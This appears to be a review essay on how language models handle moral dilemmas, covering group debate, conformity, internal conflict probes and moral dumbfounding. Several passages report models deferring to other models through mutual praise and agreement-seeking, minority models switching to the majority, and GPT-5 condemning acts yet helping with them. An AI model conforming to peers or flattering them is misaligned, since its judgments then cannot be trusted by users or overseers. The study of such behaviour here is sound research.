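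Keshmirian and colleagues also describe a different profile for each model, and some of these descriptions changed between versions. They first described GPT-4.1 as a rule-follower that makes exceptions when the benefits are large, but the poster gives it "an impartial utilitarian profile", which does not fit its fall in impartial beneficence. The poster describes Llama 3.3 as favouring the greater good even when this breaks norms, Gemma 3 as doing so only within the norms, and Qwen3 and QwQ as more willing to act when acting brings the most benefit. The models probably differ, but these descriptions are too unsettled to explain the shift.

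### What else a discussion adds

A discussion gives a model reasons, but also more text, more repetition, another copy's ratings and an instruction to agree. In the prompt, the stated goal was "to come to a group consensus", and the copies were asked to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it.

Something other than agreement or exaggeration must have raised the groups' ratings. Copies of one model start from the same range of opinions, so if they only moved towards each other, their ratings would cluster around the solo average. Exaggerating their starting view would have lowered the ratings, since the solo ratings were already on the disapproving side.

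The discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print in full gives some idea of what that might be. It concerns a wartime doctor who will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands over one. The first copy immediately points out that choosing one child might save the other, and gives a rating of 2. The next ratings are 3, 4 and 5, and by the last round both copies give 6. In private ratings afterwards, one copy gives 7 and the other 6.

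Both copies are given the number of children saved at the start, and it never changes, so it can hardly explain the rise in acceptability ratings. The new arguments concern coercion, empathy for the parent and "moral resilience", and later turns mostly repeat them. One copy repeatedly suggests that "a higher score might be warranted". Every turn after the first includes "I appreciate", followed by praise for the other copy's contribution. In this polite exchange, the copies seem to persuade each other to be more lenient. This is only one discussion, but it shows how ratings can rise because a model increasingly excuses a desperate person, with no change in how it weighs lives against rules.

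Politeness also complicates the evidence on emotion. Keshmirian and colleagues found that one text classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments as disgust. They describe this as a move from negative to neutral emotions that reflects the utilitarian shift. A second classifier labelled 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments as approval, but some of that approval may be for the other copy's remarks rather than the sacrifice.

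The private ratings do not remove these influences. In the human study, people's own judgments were unchanged after the discussion, which let the researchers identify conformity. A model giving its private rating still had the discussion in its input, including every earlier rating. It had no separate opinion to return to, so its higher rating cannot show that the arguments persuaded it.

### Controls and mixed pairs

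Having a model debate itself would be a useful control, because it would produce a long exchange without a partner. Keshmirian and colleagues describe such a test on their poster, in which one model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning, but they do not give the result. Paper Notes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a machine-written summary, reports no significant shift. The summary is a weak source, since it also wrongly describes one of the positive shifts on the poster as a move towards deontology. If the summary is right about the self-debate, a longer exchange is not enough on its own to raise the ratings. The test would still not show whether the ratings rise because models have a partner or because they seek agreement, since a model told to criticise itself has neither a partner nor a reason to seek agreement.

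In this follow-up, two copies of the same model shifted by +0.29, towards approving the sacrifice, while pairs of different models shifted by −0.30, away from it. If exchanging arguments generally favoured the utilitarian verdict, the mixed pairs should also have shifted towards it. However, pairs of models of different sizes shifted by +1.40, so mixing models does not always reduce approval of the sacrifice.

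In another follow-up, Keshmirian and colleagues told some models to reason from rules and others to reason from outcomes. Pairs in which both models reasoned from rules became more utilitarian during the discussion, by 0.38, while mixed pairs became less utilitarian, by 0.32. Keshmirian and colleagues recommend mixing moral frameworks to undo the usual shift.

The models might also have followed their assigned roles less closely as the discussion went on. If so, two models told to follow rules, which start with unusually low ratings, would move up towards their ordinary view, and a model told to maximise outcomes would move down from its high starting point. This would resemble the return to a default that Yuan and colleagues propose for single models. Pairing two models told to reason from outcomes would test this explanation, because their ratings should fall, but the poster reports no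 such pair.

### Larger groups and other ways of reaching agreement

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models vote privately on 1,000 self-driving-car dilemmas and then debate those on which they disagreed. The models reached unanimity in 94.7% of the dilemmas, but their joint decisions were further from human preferences than their private votes had been. On the preference for saving more lives, the gap between models and people grew from 6 to 26 percentage points. Todorov and colleagues attribute the change to models settling on simple rules such as "always save humans". That suggests the groups came to favour saving more lives more strongly than people do, though the reported gap could be in either direction.

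Conformity could produce such a change without any new argument. Suppose that each of five models independently votes to save more people 80% of the time, and that the minority always switches to the majority's answer. At least three models will vote to save more people 94% of the time, and the group will then agree on that choice. Todorov and colleagues found that models in the minority switched sides exceptionally often. The same process would make a group less utilitarian on a dilemma like the footbridge if most of its members initially opposed pushing the man.

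Human groups may work differently. *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (2020) found that minority influence significantly affected how utilitarian a group became, but majority influence did not.

How much a model conforms also depends on whether the models answer at the same time or in turns. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 contested quarrels from Reddit. They told the models not to change a verdict merely to reach consensus. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of quarrels, compared with 28% to 41% for the other two. When the models took turns, so that later speakers saw earlier verdicts before giving their own, GPT-4.1 conformed strongly.

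GPT-4.1 therefore seemed likely to adopt another model's answers in one format but not in the other, although it saw that model's reasons in both. The model copies in Keshmirian and colleagues' study also took turns. Having them answer simultaneously would help show how much of the rise in their ratings came from following the previous speaker.

In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, models that moved from disagreement to consensus also came to cite more similar values. The overlap between the values they cited grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates where they never agreed. The models may have persuaded each other, or the one that changed its verdict may have adopted the other's vocabulary as well.

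*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) shows that consensus can depend heavily on procedure. Three models represented different parties to an ethical dispute. After three rounds of open debate with a fixed list of actions, all three agreed in only 6% of cases. When their requested changes were instead combined into a single proposal that each had to accept or reject, all three accepted it in 95% of cases. The proposal met nearly all of their requests, so they were not merely complying, but they could accept it without changing their minds about the original dispute.

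## Do models show conflict between competing moral responses?

When several models debate a dilemma, the transcript shows their disagreement. A single model might also have competing responses, such as an aversion to pushing a man off a footbridge and a judgment that pushing him would save more lives, but that conflict would be much harder to observe. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they rely on indirect signs.

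### Signs of conflict in people

Greene looked for signs of conflict in slow answers and brain activity. For *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene's group scanned people as they judged difficult dilemmas like the crying baby case. These dilemmas engaged the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that neuroscientists link to abstract reasoning and control.

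Slow answers alone are weak evidence of conflict, because people are also slow to give answers that are unusual for them. Baron and Gürçay allowed for this in a meta-analysis of 26 data sets and found that when a person was equally likely to give either verdict, the utilitarian one took no longer. It should have taken longer if people reach it by first overriding an emotional response.

Białek and De Neys measured how confident people were in their answers to two versions of moral dilemmas. In the high-conflict version, killing one person would save five. In the low-conflict version, killing five would save one, so the rule against killing and the consequences both support refusing. People who refused in both versions were about 12% less confident in the high-conflict one, a drop of roughly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The chance to save five people had evidently influenced them, but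 not enough to change their answer.

In three experiments with nearly 500 people, Białek and De Neys also tested whether noticing the conflict takes effort. Half of the participants memorized a complicated pattern of dots while they decided, and the other half memorized a simple row. Those with the harder pattern were no less sensitive to the conflict, as measured by their ratings of confidence or, in the third experiment, of how difficult and conflicting they found the decision. Białek and De Neys conclude that both responses are intuitive. The harder pattern may have left people with some capacity to deliberate, since it reduced approval of the sacrifice in only one of the three experiments. But if they are right, conflict can be present before slow reasoning begins, and a model's direct answers might show it too.

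Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, asked 464 people how conflicted they felt about such dilemmas. All the dilemmas involved killing someone directly, but the reasons ranged from saving five people to saving 100,000 by killing someone who would die anyway. People who called the killing "totally wrong" or "totally right" felt less conflicted than those who chose a verdict in between. People who leaned towards approval felt more conflict than those who leaned towards disapproval when the reasons for killing were weakest, and less when the reasons were strongest.

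Conflict therefore seems to depend on how evenly matched a person finds the considerations. Response time was only weakly related to reported conflict, with a correlation of 0.28 in the one experiment where Rosas and colleagues timed each judgment.

### Three meanings of conflict

Conflict in a language model could mean three things. The first is uncertainty, where the model's answers are spread over the options for whatever reason. The second is competing considerations, where the harm and the number of lives pull the answer in opposite directions. The third is an override, where the model's quick response favours one verdict and slower reasoning replaces it with the other.

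A model can show uncertainty, competing considerations or an override without showing the others. If it misunderstands a question and answers at random, it is uncertain, but no considerations are competing. If it always refuses to push the man in the footbridge dilemma, but would refuse more firmly if pushing him saved fewer lives, considerations are competing even though its answers never vary. An override requires a first verdict, a different later one, and reasoning that caused the change.

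### Divided answers

The simplest sign to measure is a split between Yes and No. An experimenter can read the two probabilities directly from some models, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Choice entropy summarises the split in one number. If *p* is the share of Yes answers, then

*H* = −*p* · log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) · log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is zero when the model always gives the same answer and one bit when it is evenly divided.

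Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, applied this kind of measure to 28 models. They wrote 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. Most models answered the obvious scenarios consistently and were divided on the ambiguous ones, so entropy roughly follows what people find debatable.

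But some models were also divided on the obvious scenarios, often because their answers depended on the wording. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms to separate this effect from real uncertainty. Suppose one model always answers Yes to three of the forms and No to the other three, while a second model is evenly divided on every form. Both have an entropy of one bit overall, but within each form the first model's entropy is zero and the second's is still one bit, so only the second is uncertain about the question itself.

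The OpenAI results on the trolley problem show that relying on a single wording can be misleading. In 2025, GPT-4o's clear answers to the short switch prompt were split almost evenly (an entropy of 0.99 bits), while its clear answers about the footbridge were nearly all the same (an entropy close to zero). By this measure, there was more conflict over pulling the lever than over pushing the man, the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. But the split over the lever disappeared when Himmelreich's prompt described the case in full.

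Sampling settings also affect how evenly a model's answers split. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 turns a 90–10 split into about 86–14, which increases the entropy from 0.47 to 0.58 bits with no change in the model or the dilemma. A model that tends to choose whichever option comes first can also produce an even split if the experimenter alternates the order.

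Low entropy does not rule out competing considerations either. The people in Białek and De Neys's experiments who refused in both versions would have had an entropy of zero, and their conflict appeared only in their confidence. For a model, the nearest equivalent to confidence is the probability of No in a direct answer. Suppose this probability is 0.99 when pushing five people would save one, and 0.85 when pushing one would save five. The model still refuses, but the number of lives has had some influence.

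### Longer reasoning

People may take longer over a hard choice, and reasoning-trained models may write more. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared these two responses to difficulty in content moderation. The study was first released in 2025 and later extended to newer models. In it, 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi-VL 16B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

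Some pairs were easy because one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other. In closely matched pairs, both posts contained the same slur or neither contained any. People took 31% longer on the matched pairs than on the others. The models' chains of thought were also longer for the matched pairs, with increases ranging from 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

Davidson then correlated people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens, first for single pairs and then for averages over similar pairs:

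| Pairs grouped by | Number of groups | Correlation, range over six models | Highest possible, given noise in the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | – | 0.15 to 0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

The correlation is low for single pairs partly because one person's response time also depends on factors such as reading speed and attention. Averaging removes most of this noise. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed as low as for single pairs, so averaging alone does not create the correlation. The kinds of choice that are hard for people are therefore largely the same as those that are hard for models, but the length of one chain is a poor predictor of one person's response time.

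But a choice can be hard even if it involves no moral conflict. Matching the slurs removes the most obvious reason to choose one post over the other, without adding an opposing reason. Three raters read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning and found that the posts' topics came up in 95% of cases when the slurs matched and 78% when they differed. Likes and replies also came up more often when the slurs matched. Gemini seems to have used these details as tie-breakers.

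Agreement with people also fell as the models wrote more. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time. On the fifth where it reasoned most, it did so 51% to 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This pattern fits uncertainty better than a clash between two strong principles.

Reasoning can be long for other reasons. Training may have taught models to write more about anything that looks like a difficult problem, and some of the text may contribute nothing to the answer. Davidson could at least rule out longer questions as the main cause, because the posts were all of similar length.

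The lengths also do not show that models switch between a fast process and a slow one. In five of the six models, the lengths clustered around two peaks, one short and one long, while human response times had a single peak. But as Davidson points out, one process applied to a mix of easy and hard pairs could also produce two peaks. Greene's more specific prediction, that approving of a sacrifice takes longer than rejecting it, does not apply to this task because neither post is the utilitarian choice.

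### Changes of mind during reasoning

A model might favour No early in its chain of thought and end with Yes. Experimenters can look for such reversals by interrupting the chain after each sentence and making the model give a verdict, as Yuan and colleagues did for honest and deceptive answers.

Some reversals will happen by chance. If a model's probability of Yes stays at 0.5 and the experimenter samples one verdict after each sentence, half of all pairs of consecutive verdicts will differ on average. With a constant probability of 0.9, 18% will. Recording the probabilities instead of sampling verdicts avoids this problem, because the probabilities don't change in either example.

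Style is a harder problem to solve. Careful writing about ethics usually presents one side and then the other, so a model that has learned to write this way may argue against the push and then for it, whatever verdict it is going to give. If the model is made to give a verdict halfway through, it might just follow its most recent paragraph. Its answer would still have changed, but the order of the paragraphs could have caused the change.

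A reasoning chain without reversals does not show that there is no conflict, either. In *Moral Intuitions and Moral Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Korotkova and Deviatko (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to high-conflict dilemmas with people's verdicts and justifications. They concluded that ChatGPT could guess the most popular verdicts but did not reproduce the contradictions in how people decide. They report no figures in their conference abstract, and the difference may come from how tidily ChatGPT writes.

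Even people swerve from the utilitarian answer to the deontological one about as often as the other way round. Koop found this by tracking the mouse pointer as people moved it towards an answer on the screen. If deliberation were overriding a deontological intuition, most swerves would be towards the utilitarian answer.

### Opposed signals inside a model

Researchers can also look for conflict in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. They can train a linear probe, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. If a probe can distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, the activations contain information that separates the two, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

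Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe on scenarios about duties and another on scenarios about consequences. Both sets came from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions with set answers. They then measured how strongly the two probes disagreed about a scenario:

*C* = |*p*_d − *p*_u| × min(*c*_d, *c*_u), where *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|

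Here *p*_d and *p*_u are the probabilities from the deontological and utilitarian probes, and *c* is each probe's confidence, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. The score *C* is meant to be high only when both probes are confident and they disagree. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, they differ by 0.7 and the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so *C* = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.45, they differ by 0.45, but the second probe's confidence is 0.1, so *C* = 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045.

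Two probes that agree can score higher than two that disagree. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.7 are both above 0.5, so the probes agree, yet they give *C* = 0.29 × 0.4 = 0.116. That is more than twice the score for 0.9 and 0.45, which are on opposite sides of 0.5. The probes must disagree to produce a score near the top of the range, but they may not have to for a middling score.

To test whether this internal disagreement affects a model's choices, Xu and colleagues took scenarios with conflict scores in the top and bottom quarters. They collected ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.2 and calculated the entropy of the choices. Answers were more divided in scenarios with higher conflict scores. The correlation was 0.36 in Mistral-7B (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56), 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

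A correlation of 0.36 means the score accounts for about 13% of the variation in entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios probably made the relationship look stronger than it would be across all of them. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge they did not control for the difficulty of the scenarios. A confusing scenario could make both the probes and the model's answers erratic, even if no moral considerations were competing.

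Later checks by Xu and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about the probes. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones, so the predictions depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's text. They also pushed the model's activations in the directions the probes had identified. This changed whether the model preferred option A or option B but did not make its answers more ethically accurate.

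The probes were also often confident when they were wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on everyday moral scenarios classified justice scenarios correctly only 51% of the time, roughly chance, but remained highly confident. If a deontological probe was confidently wrong in this way about a scenario on consequences, it would produce a high conflict score even with no conflict in the model.

### Two values in one dilemma

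In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026), Reblitz-Richardson used probes to study how models represent a dilemma before they give a verdict. The models were three small base models from Ai2, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, each to recognise one value: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so the values can be compared geometrically.

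For each of the 15 pairs of values, Reblitz-Richardson trained another probe to distinguish 20 short dilemmas from neutral sentences. In one dilemma that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would leave the patient in agony for hours longer. If the model had already settled such dilemmas in favour of care, one might expect the probe's direction to resemble the care direction much more than the authority direction.

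In the smallest model, both competing values remained present in the representation of nearly every kind of dilemma. They contributed almost equally, with an average share of 0.486 for the first value, where 0.5 is an even balance. The share was between 0.40 and 0.58 in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception was fairness against sanctity, where sanctity dominated.

However, the two values together explained only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for pairs of unrelated values. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as specific to conflict and concludes that the model "represents moral tension itself", but elsewhere in the paper suggests that much of it may come from style, because the dilemmas were brief stories and the single-value sentences were plain statements.

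The balance between the values also has a simple alternative explanation. A sentence about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve pain mentions both protocol and pain, so a model that encoded only the sentence's topics would represent both. A better comparison than neutral text would be a sentence in which the values agree, such as one about a nurse who relieves pain by following protocol. If the model represented the two sentences differently, the difference might reflect the conflict. The experiment also collected no verdicts, so it cannot show that either value affected one.

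### A test for override

Of the three, researchers have clearly shown only uncertainty in models. The behavioural evidence for competing considerations is at least as good as the evidence from probes. When Yang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2-90B dilemmas as text, it was much more willing to sacrifice one person to save ten than ten to save one, so the number of lives clearly affected its choices. But it still refused to sacrifice one to save ten about 40% of the time, perhaps because of an aversion to harm or a general reluctance to act.

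No study has shown deliberation overriding an intuitive moral response in a language model. The closest evidence comes from Huang's study, where reasoning switched GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings from favoring the rule to favoring the greater good in four dilemmas. But Huang did not include matched dilemmas in which the drastic action would do more harm than good, so reasoning might have made Luna more likely to accept drastic action in general. Any long text before the answer might also have had the same effect.

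A better test would use pairs of dilemmas that differ only in their numbers, as Białek and De Neys did. The high-conflict version would ask about pushing one man off a bridge to save five, and the low-conflict version about pushing five men off to save one. The wording and length would be the same, so neither could explain a difference between them. The experimenter would first read the probability of Yes in a direct answer, averaged over several wordings. The same checkpoint would then either reason about the dilemma or restate it at similar length, and give a second verdict. An override would produce results like these invented ones:

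| Probability of Yes | Direct answer | After restating | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one to save five | 20% | 22% | 70% |
| Push five to save one | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Suppose the model first rejects pushing, and reasoning reverses that verdict only when the consequences favour pushing. If the model is then made to give a verdict after each sentence of its reasoning, the probability of Yes should start low and rise as the reasoning turns to the number of lives. If the initial response resists being overturned, chains of reasoning that end in Yes should also be longer than those that end in No.

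Other results would point to other explanations. If the direct answers to the high-conflict version were evenly split and reasoning moved them towards No as often as towards Yes, the model would merely be uncertain. If Yes stayed at 20% after reasoning, the five lives would affect the model's judgment but not enough to change it, as with the people who refused with less confidence. If reasoning also raised approval of pushing five men to save one, it would be making the model more willing to act regardless of the consequences.

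The choice of model matters because an override requires an initial No. Most of the models Madur tested would qualify, but Gemini 3 Flash would not, because it approved of the push from the start.

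## Do models condemn harmless taboos without being able to say why?

In a sacrificial dilemma somebody gets hurt, so anyone who rejects the sacrifice has an obvious reason. Psychologists have also written stories in which people break a taboo without harming anyone. Many readers still condemn the act, and some eventually admit that they cannot say why, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. It is well-known evidence for Haidt's social intuitionist model, because people who keep a verdict after giving up every reason they offered for it probably did not reach it through those reasons.

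### The siblings and the dog

In the most famous story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France, decide to have sex once. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and never do it again. In another, a car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the dog and eat it.

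The dog story comes from a 1993 study that Haidt and two colleagues ran in the United States and Brazil. Haidt recalls in *Moral Psychology* that verdicts on such stories differed more between social classes within each country than between the two countries. So whether a model's verdict looks human depends a good deal on which people it is compared with.

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) presented the siblings' story to about 30 American students in interviews. The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception, and if a student said the siblings would suffer, the interviewer replied that in the story they did not. At the start, 20% of the students thought the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% still condemned it. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some were flustered when they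 ran out of reasons, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that it was just wrong.

For almost two decades this small study, which never went through peer review, was the only direct evidence for dumbfounding. The 68% figure also overestimates how common dumbfounding is, because it includes everyone who kept their verdict, even those who still had a reason.

### Did people believe that nobody was harmed?

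The interviewer's rebuttals work only if people accept the details of the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found these details, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that neither they nor people close to them would suffer bad consequences (20).

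Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 19 heard the counterargument and none changed their verdict. All 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. Fifteen of them also said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

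The students dropped some reasons that the counterargument had not addressed. Someone can condemn the siblings for risking their relationship, just as they can condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Ten students had said that the act broke a moral rule. Seven of them said they were dumbfounded soon after hearing that no harm had occurred, although the absence of harm does not rebut an appeal to a rule.

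In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason left to condemn the siblings. Out of 53, only 14 both believed that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four reversed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and a third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, which left one dumbfounded student out of the 53.

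Haidt's view could still be right. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong. If so, their belief in the harm is sincere and gives them a reason for their verdict, but it did not produce the verdict.

### Stricter criteria, and higher rates

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues repeated the interviews with four stories. Participants admitted they had no reason in 17% of cases and fell back on statements such as "it's just wrong" in another 9%.

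In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues then challenged how Royzman and colleagues had ruled people out. People can agree with a reason someone suggests without having based their judgment on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, Pat replies "Yeah exactly!", accepting a further reason for a decision he had already made.

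The studies measured dumbfounding with a question in an online survey. After reading rebuttals of the usual objections, people could say that there was nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The last answer counted as dumbfounding. A reason kept people from being counted as dumbfounded only if they had both mentioned it in their own words and endorsed it when a question suggested it. In the second and third studies, an objection about possible harm counted only if people also applied it elsewhere, for instance to boxing.

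| Sample | Admitted having no reason | Still dumbfounded by Royzman's criteria | Still dumbfounded by McHugh's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 (18%) | 0 | 8 (7%) |
| 111 | 21 (19%) | 2 (2%) | 10 (9%) |
| 502 | 88 (18%) | 9 (2%) | 69 (14%) |

The two groups of researchers disagree more about how to count than about the data. By Royzman's criteria, McHugh's largest sample gives almost the same rate as Royzman's own. The case for relaxing those criteria is fairly strong. In the first study, 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had endorsed a principle that would condemn it, so they plainly weren't judging by that principle. But the boxing test seems too demanding. Only one person in the second study passed it, and someone can object to risking a family relationship for fun without objecting to every risky activity.

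Dumbfounding also occurs outside the West and in judgments of harmful acts. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found it in China, in India and in a mostly Middle Eastern and North African sample. Of the 215 people in that last sample who judged the dog story, 162 condemned the family and 41 admitted after the rebuttals that they had no reason. In India, 18% admitted this for the siblings and 26% for the footbridge case.

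The footbridge figure is surprising, since anyone who objects to pushing the man can say that it kills him. Perhaps the rebuttals persuaded people that this reason did not count. Or perhaps some chose the option to avoid having to type a reason, as those who claimed to have one did. Either way, choosing it is imperfect evidence that a person has no reason.

If dumbfounding happens because intuition is faster than slow reasoning, cognitive load should make it more common. In *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) ran four experiments that put people under cognitive load and three that tried to help them find reasons. The experiments gave only weak evidence for the explanations being tested.

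### Models' verdicts on the same stories

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports an early test of Delphi, a model trained to give short moral verdicts, on Haidt's five harmless stories from 1993. Delphi's other answers had suggested a morality based mostly on harm, so the researchers expected it to be lenient, as people with that kind of morality are. But it condemned all five acts, including eating the dog.

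Later chatbots vary more. Two of the five models that Madur tested in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, accepted consensual cannibalism and flag desecration when thinking mode was off.

The most direct comparison with people is *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a 2025 preprint on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model. The models' verdicts on harmless taboos were similar to people's but slightly more lenient, and the models were less likely to say that someone should stop the act. How bothersome the models rated an act predicted how wrong they judged it, but how harmful they rated it did not. The preprint treats bother as a counterpart to an emotional reaction and concludes that the models reproduce the structure of human moral intuition.

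That conclusion needs some caution. The stories say that nobody is harmed. If a model accepts this and always rates the harm at 1 or 2 out of 7, its harm ratings hardly vary, so they cannot explain why it condemns one act more than another. "Bothersome" and "wrong" also both express disapproval, so a model trained on human writing could link the words without anything that works like an emotion.

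Researchers also dispute whether people's judgments have this structure. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, doubt that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed predicted condemnation after controlling for disgust, but disgust did not predict it after controlling for doubt. If they are right, a model whose verdicts track bother but not harm differs importantly from people, perhaps simply because it is better at accepting a story's claim that no harm was done.

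### Condemning an act and helping with it

The preprint's second study tested GPT-5 as an agent that could act on requests. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when asked to make one possible. The preprint describes this as a failure to turn moral judgment into moral restraint. In a control scenario where the user openly intended harm, GPT-5 always refused.

GPT-5's verdicts can be read more charitably, because people often disapprove of something harmless and still think it is none of their business. Haidt's 1993 study allowed for this by treating willingness to punish as one of two signs that a person saw an act as truly immoral. By that standard, GPT-5's verdicts may be closer to distaste than to moral condemnation. GPT-5 may also be reporting what most people think, like the student who said "not OK" and meant only that society disapproves. A model trained on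 human writing could easily do this, and would then have no verdict of its own to act on.

Other developers' models might behave differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. The requests were not specifically about harmless taboos, but the results show how much compliance varies between models.

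### Why condemnation is not enough

None of these results shows that a model is dumbfounded. For that, the model would also have to keep its verdict after its reasons were rebutted, and admit that it had no reason left. Delphi could not meet the second condition, because it gave verdicts without arguing for them. The main findings about GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 concern ratings and compliance, so they do not establish either condition.

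The second condition is hard for any chatbot to meet, because a fluent model can nearly always produce another reason. Students under questioning get tired or embarrassed, or run out of things to say. A model asked why the family should not have eaten the dog can cite respect for the dead, the bond between owner and pet, the effect on the children, the risk of disease and the value of shared customs in one paragraph. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted 13 models' moral explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The models' explanations clustered in the top two stages far more than people's do. Reasoning at those stages appeals to social contracts and universal principles. Some models gave such explanations even for choices typical of a lower stage.

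The fact that a model keeps giving reasons is therefore weak evidence that its verdict depends on them. The model may just be better than people at finding new reasons, which would hide its dumbfounding. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of finding a new reason each time someone rebuts the last one. It will still have a reason 86% of the time after three rebuttals, and 36% of the time after 20. A test that stopped after three, as McHugh and colleagues' surveys did, would find little dumbfounding in such a model even if none of its reasons influenced its verdict.

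### A test for dumbfounding in a model

In the *Just wrong?* survey, people answered after each counterargument whether they still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason. An experimenter could ask a model the same questions over several turns, but reply to the reasons it gives instead of working through a fixed list of counterarguments.

The experimenter would ask for a verdict on the dog story and every reason for it, then remove the reasons one at a time. Some need only an added fact. If the model mentions disease, the meat was thoroughly cooked and nobody fell ill. If it mentions the children, the couple have none. After each reply, the model would say whether the act was still wrong and why. The conversation would end when the model changed its verdict, admitted that it had no reason, or reached a fixed number of turns. Each reply would fall into one of four classes:

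| Outcome | Example | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | "Then I don't think they did anything wrong." | Does the new verdict hold if the user stops arguing for it? |
| New reason | "It betrays the bond they had with the dog." | Does the model apply this reason to other cases? |
| Denial of the premises | "They would surely regret it later." | Does the model also doubt this when nobody has asked for a verdict? |
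| Admission | "I still think it was wrong, but I can't say why." | Does the model say the same about verdicts it has good reasons for? |

A model would count as dumbfounded only if it admitted that it could not justify its verdict but kept the verdict anyway. If it denied the story's premises, it would have a reason for its verdict, like most of the students studied by Royzman and colleagues, who did not believe the story.

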